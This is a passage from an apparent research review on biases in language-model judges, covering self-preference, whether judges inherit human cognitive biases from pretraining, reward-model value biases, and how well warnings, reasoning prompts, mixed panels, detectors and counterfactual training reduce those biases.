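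Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly all their ratings on two adjacent points of the scale. With all ten judges, a statistical model that allowed self-preference to differ between judges also showed no significant average effect. But self-preference varied widely between judges, with a spread of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so some may have favoured their own selections while others disfavoured theirs.

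Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure perplexity, and because the models selected ready-made sentences, their answers lacked most of what could make a model's own writing familiar to it.

The second experiment used 400 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge saw each selection described both as "your own selection" and as the work of another language model.

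| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted scores by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered selections labelled as another model's but didn't raise those labelled as its own. Familiarity and quality can't explain these changes, because the selections were the same.

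Of these results, this one comes closest to vanity, but the label could also affect what a judge expects. An unnamed language model might be a weak one, and a strong model could reasonably expect its own work to be better. Chat models may also have learned to stand by what they said earlier in a conversation. Attributing the selection to an equally capable model, or to another copy of the judge, would help separate these explanations.

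A follow-up experiment with 90 research proposals also fits poorly with vanity. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 and for excitement by 0.21, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. Vanity would not explain the lower feasibility scores. Perhaps a proposal that seems more novel also seems harder to carry out.

Vanity might therefore still apply to the label effect, but it doesn't help to explain why some judges favour a related model's answers, miss their own bugs or prefer other models' work. Even for the label effect, the case for vanity would be much stronger if a judge kept favouring its "own" work after learning that the labels were random.

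### Which remedies follow?

If judges react to authorship, the obvious remedy is to hide who wrote each answer. This is easy in a benchmark but harder when a model has to criticise and improve its own draft. Even with authorship hidden, the judge could still recognise its own style.

Rewriting the answers addresses both recognition and familiarity. Chen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. The measured self-preference of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But rewriting may also have improved the small model's answers. If the reference judges had chosen those answers 31% of the time before rewriting and 43% afterwards, a judge that picked at random would have shown almost the same drop. Training Llama and Qwen models on the same data also reduced their self-preference, from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from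 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen.

If familiarity explains the preference, correcting for likelihood may reduce it. Wataoka and colleagues propose giving a judge's verdict less weight when the answer has low perplexity for that judge, but they didn't test this. The correction could backfire when the judge finds an answer predictable because it knows the answer is correct. Users of many commercial judges also can't obtain the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

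Yang and colleagues had judges compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and then choose the answer that won the most comparisons. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, and LongCat accounted for more than half of the reduction. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased self-preference.

Using a mixed panel doesn't require knowing the cause. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families and calculated the same ratio for the panel. The last column below shows the individual judge's ratio divided by the panel's, a rough measure of how lenient the judge was towards its own programs compared with the panel.

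| Author of the LiveCodeBench programs | Ratio with the author as judge | Ratio with the panel | Author's ratio divided by panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other judges had to make the same mistake for the panel to pass one of GPT-5's faulty programs. Much of the remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore probably reflects how hard GPT-5's bugs are to find. Gemma looked neutral when it judged alone, but the panel spotted its bugs unusually easily, so Gemma was rather lenient towards itself. On IFEval, the panel didn't clearly reduce any single judge's ratio.

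The choice of panel members can also change the result. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel of all four model families and one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. Family preference may not explain all of that difference, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

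## Did judges pick up human biases from human text?

A judge's tendency to score answers from its own model family higher suggests that some of its preferences formed before it was trained as a judge. Pretraining text is an obvious possible source. People in that text follow majorities, trust experts and avoid losses, so a model that learns to predict it might learn those habits too.

This version of the inheritance explanation claims that the bias is already in the model after pretraining, and that it is there because the text showed people behaving that way. There is decent evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

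### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested when models pick up biases, using a method they call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, covers over 1,000 language tasks. They finetuned each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, producing 12 models.

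They then tested the models for 32 biases, mostly with short stories about managers' decisions. In the anchoring test, for example, a quality manager decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. One version starts with a question about whether the share should be more than 74%. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction expected of people.

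The 32 scores form a profile for each model. If instruction data cause the biases, models that share a dataset should have similar profiles. If the biases come from pretraining, models that share a base should. Itzhak and colleagues compared the groupings with a silhouette score. For each model, with a as its average distance from its own group and b as its average distance from the other group, this is

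silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means no real grouping.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Grouping the models by base worked better than grouping them by instruction data, and only the grouping by base was statistically significant. But its score of 0.104 is low, meaning that models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases. A more detailed comparison, which used the scores for individual scenarios, gave 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the instruction data. Both were significant, so instruction data mattered too.

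Itzhak and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models that other groups had made by training Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. The scores were similar, 0.096 for the base and 0.014 for the instruction data. This is useful support because these models had ordinary full training, whereas the main experiment trained only a small set of added weights. But the sample is very small. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible division would come up by chance one time in ten.

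Individual biases were much less stable than the overall profiles. The three versions of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 differed only in their seeds, yet they scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Testing only one of them could have led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of the data.

### Are the biases human ones?

The grouping result provides little evidence about whether the models copied human biases, because it measures how the base models differ. If OLMo and T5 had both picked up the same bias from human text, that bias would make their profiles more alike. Evidence of copying has to come from the direction of the scores.

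Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within 0.088 of zero as showing no bias. Their tables contain 128 average scores, one for each of 32 biases in four combinations of model and dataset. By that rule, about 80 scores show no bias, 37 show a bias in the human direction and 11 show the reverse. Human-like biases outnumber reversed ones, as the inheritance explanation predicts, although most scores show no bias.

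The framing effect and in-group bias are the best candidates for inheritance, since both were positive in all four combinations. An example of the framing effect is preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% mortality rate. But the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, was clearly reversed in three combinations and slightly negative in the fourth. Only a few of the 32 biases resemble known judge errors. One of them, the bandwagon effect, averaged between 0.01 and 0.15, with single-seed scores ranging from −0.05 to 0.31.

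Tang and Kejriwal's 2024 review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, also found a partial match. It lists thirteen human-like heuristics and biases that models had shown and seven human biases that had been absent, such as shop managers' aversion to waste. If models had copied every human bias, they would have shown those seven too. If they copied only some, they might have missed the aversion to waste, since few people write about disliking leftover stock.

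Human text can also teach a model to avoid an error. Tang and Kejriwal describe tests in which GPT-3 gave roughly correct answers to famous puzzles that mislead most people, then did far worse after small changes to the wording. It had probably seen the puzzles with their solutions. So to predict whether a model will have a bias, we need to know what its training text contained and how the model generalised from it, not just that humans wrote the text.

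"Pretraining" in this experiment also covers much more than text. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and how they divide text into tokens. T5 also learned by filling gaps in passages instead of always predicting the next token. Any of these differences could make models with the same base resemble each other. Llama 2 and Mistral have fairly similar architectures, so the check on those models makes architecture less likely to be the whole explanation, but it can't separate the effect of the text from the effects of the remaining differences.

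A proper test of whether judges copied human biases would require pretraining one architecture on several bodies of text that differ in how often people in them show a particular bias. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different texts but rejected it as too expensive. The test should also use judging tasks, since a model that resists an anchor in a budget decision might still favour an expert's answer when judging.

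### Why instruction tuning can still strengthen a bias

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers seems to contradict the cross-tuning result. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that models usually showed stronger biases after instruction tuning or preference training than before.

One test measured the certainty effect. People choosing between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000 tend to choose the larger prize. When the probabilities are quadrupled to 80% and 100%, they tend to switch to the certain $3,000. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 for this effect, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had preference training scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning.

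The two results are compatible because the researchers compared models before and after tuning in 2023, and models tuned on different data in 2025. If almost any instruction tuning brings out a tendency the base model already has, tuning will raise the scores and the base model will still determine the pattern. Results on belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, give some support to this idea. The scores below are for logically valid arguments.

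| | Before tuning | Original tuned version | Retuned on Tulu-2 | Retuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model showed much bias before tuning. Afterward, OLMo's score was negative and T5's was positive, whichever dataset the researchers used. But T5 scored only 0.10 after retraining on a sample of Flan, compared with 0.50 in the original version, so the amount or method of tuning seems to matter a lot. The researchers also chose OLMo and T5 partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. That made the test more sensitive, but we can't tell from this pair how often the base model determines the direction of a bias.

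The low scores before tuning may also be misleading. A pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. In one test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option nearly every time. A model that ignores the prices and probabilities in a question can't show a bias that depends on them.

Pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated questions and answers, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. That was about as high as the tuned version scored without examples. Pretrained Mistral probably already had the tendency but needed examples of the format to show it. The other pretrained models still scored low with examples, though, so the lack of a format doesn't explain the whole increase from pretrained to tuned models. Cheung and colleagues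 found neither omission bias nor a preference for "no" in a pretrained Llama, but it too may have had tendencies that the prompt didn't bring out.

Later training doesn't always strengthen biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

### Copying choices described in a prompt

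Yechiam and Tarabeih tested copying more directly, within a prompt. In their experiments with two currencies of equal value, the models copied people's preferences less often when doing so lowered the expected winnings. When people really did prefer one currency, the models followed that preference in 37.5% of runs if it cost nothing, and in 17.0% even if it halved the expected winnings.

In their last experiment, GPT-4o read the abstract of one of three papers that pooled earlier studies of loss aversion, then decided whether to accept a series of bets on a coin toss. Without an abstract, it weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After an abstract that reported a ratio of 1.96 for people, GPT-4o's ratio was 1.79. After one that reported 1.07, from a reanalysis Yechiam co-wrote, it was 1.04. Qwen's ratio moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 after the 1.07 abstract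 to 1.17 after the 1.96 one.

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that this surface copying persists even when the text calls the behavior a bias. Research describing biases could then lead models to show them. If their conclusion is right, a model can reproduce loss aversion without anything like the dislike of losing that is supposed to cause it in people.

The coin-toss result is less striking because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model following that instruction could reasonably have answered as the people in the paper did. The description of the earlier lottery experiment includes no such instruction, and GPT-4o's figure in that experiment ranged only from about 1.07 to 1.24, depending on whether the prompt described people as seeking gains or avoiding losses.

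Copying from a prompt also doesn't show what a model absorbs in pretraining, where the examples are scattered and often conflict. A closer test would train a model on papers about loss aversion and later offer it the bets without mentioning the papers.

### Reward models and their bases

Some of the best evidence that a judge's preferences can come from pretraining is from reward models. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends".

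The Llama-based model ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma-based one did. The gap was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed during roughly the first third of training but never closed. Experiments with a different dataset suggested that closing it takes around 100,000 pairs or more. Even that wasn't enough to bring a Qwen-based model into line with the other two. The same contrast between Llama and Gemma appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained versions, before any chat training.

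This is stronger evidence than cross-tuning about when the tendency arose, because the preference data were identical and the tendency was visible in the pretrained models. But favouring "freedom" over "love" as the greatest thing ever isn't an error. Llama and Gemma also disagree, so they can't both have copied a single human preference. They may have learned from different mixtures of human text, or the disagreement may come from other differences between them.

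Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in a politeness task. A speaker has to give someone an opinion of, say, a cake that deserves one star, and the model chooses among phrases such as "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations in all.

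Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Each dataset shifted the weights in the expected direction, towards information or towards kindness, but Qwen continued to give more weight to information than Llama did. With one training method, however, all four combinations of model and dataset ended up with about the same estimate of how much the speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the differences between them may not date from pretraining.

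The available comparisons suggest that judge errors come more from later stages of training than from the base model. Skywork-Critic showed no preference for length, though its close relative Llama 3.3 did, and two decision models built on Qwen sided with a wrong majority far more often than Qwen itself. A base model may supply a tendency to favour long or popular answers, but it doesn't determine how strong that tendency is in the finished judge.

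### What can new data or prompts change?

A bias that comes from the base isn't necessarily permanent, but removing it may take more than unbiased training data. When developers train a model to raise a reward while staying close to its base, the ideal result is

P(verdict after training) ∝ P(verdict in the base) × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The base's probabilities remain in the formula as a factor, so a tendency persists unless the reward pushes against it.

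Suppose a base model picks the padded answer 73% of the time, whether or not that answer is right, so its log-odds for padding are +1. Training then gives one point for each correct verdict, with β equal to 3. Afterwards, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 3 + 1 when the right answer is padded and 3 − 1 when it isn't, so the judge is right 98% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. The visible bias is much smaller, but padding still adds 1 to an answer's log-odds. If the judge can't tell which answer is right, it will presumably still choose the padded one about 73% of the time.

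To cancel a judge's preference for padding, the reward has to penalize padding itself. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues added answers altered to have an unwanted feature, such as a confident tone or invented references, to the training data and labeled them as rejected. They used reinforcement learning to train judges that write out their verdicts. For judges that only output scores, they used training that contrasted good answers with the altered ones. They report that this reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general accuracy. The method didn't require knowing where any bias came from.

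Prompting doesn't change the base model, but it can still have a large effect. Murthy and colleagues found that telling commercial models to be informative, or to make someone feel good, shifted their choices more than the same goals shifted people's. GPT-4o's response to a single abstract also suggests that prompts can shift even a deeply rooted tendency. But the change lasts only while the text is in the prompt, and it can go in either direction. Prompting also generally isn't an option for reward models.

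Users with access to a judge's internal activations can steer them, as in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, whatever the bias's origin. Finding the right steering strength in that paper took about 100 runs for each combination of layer, direction and bias. Other users may find it easier to switch to a judge with a different base model. Judges with different names but the same base model may share more biases than their developers' separate training data would suggest, so a mixed panel should vary the base models too.

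Developers can also intervene during pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues suggest tracking bias scores as a model learns and removing the examples that contribute most to a bias. But if models copy loss aversion even from papers that describe it as a mistake, a filter that removes only text endorsing the bias would miss some of the text that causes it.

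## Do debiasing methods made for people work on judges?

Few users of a judge can retrain it, so most attempts to correct one start with its prompt. Many of the instructions researchers try come from studies of people. These ought to help a judge too if it errs by taking the same shortcuts people do. But each method assumes something about how people think, and that assumption may not hold for a language model.

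### How the methods help people

The simplest method is to warn people about the bias. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people can correct a biased judgment only if they know that something has influenced them, want to correct for it, know the direction and size of its effect, and have enough control over their judgment to adjust it. Someone who knows about a bias but not its size may correct too little or too much.

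Asking people to consider the opposite is more specific. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People usually find the study they agree with more convincing. Telling them to be objective hardly changed this, but asking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the effect. The method depends on people being able to find objections that they don't normally look for. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes a related experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, in which people answered factual questions, considered how they might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as an ordinary second try did.

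Slowing down helps people who know a better method than the quick answer that first comes to mind. It is of little use to people who don't know how to check that answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who checks the sum can find that it costs 5 cents.

Debiasing training relies on people's ability to turn a correction into a habit. Patricia Devine and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who learned and practised five ways of countering stereotypes showed less implicit racial bias for weeks afterwards.

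A judge meets some of these conditions poorly. It has both answers in its prompt, so there may be no overlooked objection to retrieve. It carries nothing from one prompt to the next unless someone retrains it. It also has no obvious way to tell which position it favors, and this varies with the task. But a user can change one fact, such as the order of the answers, and get a new verdict from a judge with no memory of the first. Lord and colleagues could only ask people to imagine such a change.

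### Warnings

*Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested two instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the CoBBLEr benchmark. Both come from crowdsourcing, where researchers use them to get less biased labels from paid workers. An awareness reminder names the bias, as in "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." Social projection asks for the answer that most people would give.

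In the bandwagon test, a made-up majority supported each answer in turn, and the score was the share of pairs in which the judge sided with the majority both times. The reminder cut this share from 52% to 26% for GPT-3.5 and from 21% to 14% for GPT-4. It did not reduce order bias. With or without the reminder, GPT-3.5 chose the same position in both orders in 24% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 15%.

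Social projection made GPT-3.5 follow the majority in 96% of pairs and GPT-4 in 26%. Sumita and colleagues note that this conflicts with the results in people. The result is unsurprising because the prompt told the model to answer as most people would and also stated what most people thought, so following the instruction meant choosing the majority's favourite.

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies on the five judges from their study of false majorities and authorities. One was a long warning that named four biases and gave advice such as making up one's own mind before looking at what others think. They report that it brought gains of up to 19 points on preference pairs and 14 on factual questions. A general instruction to check for bias and adjust, without saying which bias, brought gains of up to 10 points on preference pairs and 16 on factual questions. Giving the judge five worked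 examples for the bias in question brought gains of up to 27 points on preference pairs, but results on factual questions were inconsistent.

Those gains are the increase in accuracy from adding the remedy when the misleading cue is present. The table also shows the judges' average accuracy with no cue.

| Misleading cue and task | No cue | Cue only | Cue and warning | Cue and self-check | Cue and worked examples |
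|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preference pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| Authority, preference pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

Some remedies worked in the first and last rows. The warning restored all the accuracy lost to the false majority on preference pairs, and both the warning and the self-check restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the false authority in chemistry. In the other two rows the cue had hardly lowered accuracy, so there was little to restore. The worked examples still raised accuracy by 14 points on the preference pairs with an authority. The cue had lowered accuracy there by only one point, so undoing its effect can't explain the gain.

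The examples may have taught the judges to reject whichever option a claimed majority or authority supports, since that option is wrong in the published examples for both. With two answers, that rule is always right in this test. With ten chemistry options, it removes only one, which would explain why the examples helped so much more on pairs. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain all the results. With a false majority and the examples, Llama 3.3 scored 81% on chemistry, up from 35% with neither, while GPT-4o fell from 43% to 30%.

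Gains for individual judges should also be read with caution because the judges' accuracy varied so much. Without any cue, DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of the chemistry questions right in the majority test and 95% in the distraction test.

None of the remedies did much to reduce position bias. Average accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 points, depending on the remedy, the task and the position of the right answer. (The paper's text reports a 6-point gain from the examples when the right answer came first in a pair, but its results table shows a 5-point loss.) The published example for position bias includes a statement that the first option is most likely correct, then explains why to ignore it. This gives the judge practice in resisting a misleading hint, but the position test contains no such hint, only options in a particular order.

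A warning may therefore work best when it points to text the judge can disregard, such as a sentence about a majority or a professor. Order isn't a piece of text, and its effect has no fixed direction to correct for. Earlier tests of instructions to ignore order or labels fit this explanation, since some of them made the bias slightly worse. But such text can still bias a judge after a warning. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid specific biases. Its accuracy rose only from 65.6% to 66.4% when a false majority opposed the right answer, and from 56.2% to 57.6% when the wrong answer was much longer.

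### Second thoughts

Hills argues that language models hold counter-arguments and contrary evidence that they don't produce unless asked. To show this, Hills asked ChatGPT "could you be wrong?" after it answered. In one case, ChatGPT had assigned words such as "home" and "children" to Sara and words such as "salary" and "office" to John. When asked, it pointed out that it had followed traditional gender roles. In another, it had explained the theory that too much choice makes people unhappy with what they choose, without mentioning a large meta-analysis that put the average effect near zero. When asked, it brought up the controversy over the theory. Hills ran each case more than ten times, with similar results.

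None of these cases involved judging, and the first answer in each had a known flaw, so they don't show whether the question helps separate bad answers from good ones. Hills also reports that asking the question repeatedly about a moral dilemma eventually brought up the relevant bias, omission bias, "along with many others", but a long enough list of possible faults will include the real one.

Asking a judge to reconsider can lower its accuracy if it reverses too many right verdicts. Suppose a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a follow-up question makes it reverse 30% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones. It gains 6 correct verdicts and loses 8, so its accuracy falls to 78%, even though it was three times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one.

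Wang and colleagues' study of a self-check is a closer test, because it at least measured accuracy. They conclude that the self-check works particularly well for reasoning models, but on the chemistry questions the two reasoning judges gained slightly less than the three others. Their average gains were 7.5 points against a false majority and 15.5 against a false authority, compared with 7.7 and 16 for the others. No judge in these experiments was asked to make the best case for the answer it had rejected, which would be closer to what Lord and colleagues did.

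### Reasoning before the verdict

The 2026 study *Judging the Judges* compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges. Two of them can stand in for slow, careful thinking. One required the judge to analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict. The other had it fill in a rubric, scoring accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. A combined strategy put both into a single prompt, ran it with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

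The table shows how many percentage points each strategy added to a judge's agreement with human verdicts. MT-Bench contains ordinary conversations. LLMBar contains pairs of answers in which one is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | Step by step, MT-Bench | Step by step, LLMBar | Rubric, MT-Bench | Rubric, LLMBar | Combined, MT-Bench | Combined, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
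| Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.2 | +13.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +11.5 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +7.5 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +4.0 | +2.2 | −8.0 | +4.5 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +0.4 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | +0.7 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |

Reasoning step by step never lowered agreement but raised it substantially only for Claude. The combined strategy did best on MT-Bench and badly on LLMBar for three judges. It did badly on LLMBar partly because every pair there has a clear winner, so each tie counted as a mistake.

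Agreement with people doesn't directly measure bias. The study's largest bias was a preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the plain one, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for Claude. Step-by-step reasoning lowered these figures to 0.60 and 0.49, which is useful but leaves most of the preference in place. No strategy reduced the preference for padded answers in every judge.

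Some models now reason at length without being asked. Zhou and colleagues tested twelve kinds of cue that favoured the worse answer, and measured how often adding one made a judge's correct verdict wrong. The rate was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini, compared with 35.2% for GPT-3.5. They conclude that strong reasoning helps reduce bias.

But Kimi K2, a capable model that answers without a long reasoning phase, scored 12.4%. The measure also counts only verdicts that changed from right to wrong. Many changed from wrong to right, and when both kinds of change are counted, the cues lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points for Claude and Kimi K2, and by 4 to 5 points for R1 and o4-mini. These models therefore probably do better than GPT-3.5 in large part because they are more capable in general.

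Reasoning helped more with some biases than with others. Changing the order of the answers turned 25% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts into wrong ones, compared with 8% to 10% for the three reasoning judges. Making the worse answer longer did so for 13% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts, 11% of Claude's, 23% of R1's and 31% of o4-mini's. If reasoning worked by overriding hasty shortcuts in general, it should have helped with length as well.

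Reasoning could also help for a simpler reason. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and it can use what it has already written. Writing an analysis before the verdict therefore gives it more computation and lets it use intermediate results, such as a mistake it has found in one answer, when it decides. This would help a judge whether or not it had a fast, intuitive process to override.

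### Psychology's methods outside judging

*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to transfer a human training programme to language models, but it addresses social stereotypes rather than verdicts. It turns the five practices from Devine's programme into three-step procedures. In "individuation", for example, the model attends to the individual instead of the group, gathers details about that person, and adjusts its first judgment. The model learns the procedures from worked examples in the prompt, from retraining on 500 examples, or by revising its own answer.

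On five tests of social bias, the top two methods for each of three models both used revision, either alone or combined with retraining, and outperformed eleven existing methods. Retraining alone helped little. Training on gender stereotypes also reduced bias about other groups by up to 14.8%.

Raj and colleagues compared the five practices in Llama 3.1 8B and found that all of them worked about equally well, although in people they are supposed to work in different ways. One of the two most effective was positive contact, a prompt to recall a constructive interaction with a member of the stereotyped group. A language model has no such interaction to remember, so the prompt must have worked in some other way, perhaps by getting the model to write favourably about the group before it answered. Raj and colleagues say they don't claim that the model reduces bias in the way a person does.

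Advice from psychology can also do harm. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models questions that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal irrational choices in people. In the first question of one pair, the model has $1,000 and chooses between gaining $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, it has $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final outcomes, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

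Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on people's mistakes and an instruction to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%. These last two results rest on only three questions, and the models are from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

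Bini and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. But the four-step procedure also added a long passage to the prompt, and they don't report that it did any harm. Copying seems more likely, because in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, models took up a human bias after reading about it, even when the text called it a bias. A person who reads about loss aversion learns to watch for it, but a model may also treat the description as an example of what to write. Explaining a bias to a judge in detail could therefore strengthen the bias, so it's worth checking whether it does.

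### Remedies with no human model

Other remedies make no assumption about how the judge reaches its verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a separate model to detect bias in them. This detector takes the question, the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis, and classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If it classifies the verdict as biased, the judge is given the analysis and decides again. They trained detectors of four sizes on about 1,670 analyses written by a larger reasoning model.

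With the 8-billion-parameter detector, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% against a false majority and from 56% to 94% against a longer wrong answer, where the plain warning had added about one point. On the test with longer wrong answers, telling GPT-4o only whether the detector had found bias raised its accuracy from 72% to 76%, and including the detector's analysis raised it to 91%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the analysis rather than the bare label, which is much like a warning.

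Some of that benefit was probably help with the mathematics. In this test, the right answer was just the final number, and the wrong one was a full solution by a weak model. The detector's analysis compares the two, so it can reveal which is correct. With the detector, the small judge Llama 3.1 8B went from 20% to 92%. But it was right on both this version and the original, where the answers were of similar length, for only 44% of the problems. It therefore failed the original version of at least 48% of them (92 − 44), so it scored no more than 52% when length was hardly an issue. Removing length bias alone could not have raised its score to 92%.

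The detector also did less well on other researchers' tests. On two established benchmarks with added length or majority cues, it raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while the largest detector raised accuracy by 5 to 11. Yang and colleagues found that bigger judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more likely to keep a verdict after the detector flagged it.

Training a model to judge doesn't by itself protect it from bias. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, four models trained as judges had error rates of 24% to 42%. Prometheus 2, a larger relative of one of those four, was right only 1.4% of the time in Yang and colleagues' majority test. The content of the training data matters more. Training against particular cues, as Zhou and colleagues did with their twelve types and others have done with counterfactual pairs, reduces the biases it targets.

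Better general data may help too. Skywork trained its second series of reward models on a larger and more carefully filtered dataset than its first. In the versions based on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which cues overturned correct preferences fell from 20.6% in the first series to 11.4% in the second, and from 46.8% to 20.4% for attractive formatting. The two versions may also differ in ways besides their training data.

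### Predictions and outcomes

Warnings and slower reasoning should help if the heuristic explanation of judges' errors is right, but they should not help reliably if the artifact explanation is right. The results differ from one bias to another.

| Judge error | Human-style remedies | Other remedies | Closer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a majority | The reminder halved it in GPT-3.5, and a warning removed its cost on preference pairs, but a warning barely helped Llama 3.1 70B | The detector added 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B | Heuristic, in some judges |
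| Deferring to an authority | A warning and a self-check recovered most of the loss in chemistry | Newer Skywork data roughly halved an already low rate | Heuristic, on factual questions |
| Position | Warnings did almost nothing | Swapping the order exposes it, and the detector made verdicts somewhat more consistent | Artifact |
| Length | The reminder slightly increased it in GPT-3.5, and turned a small preference for long answers into a smaller one for short answers in GPT-4 | Counterfactual training pairs reduced it | Artifact |
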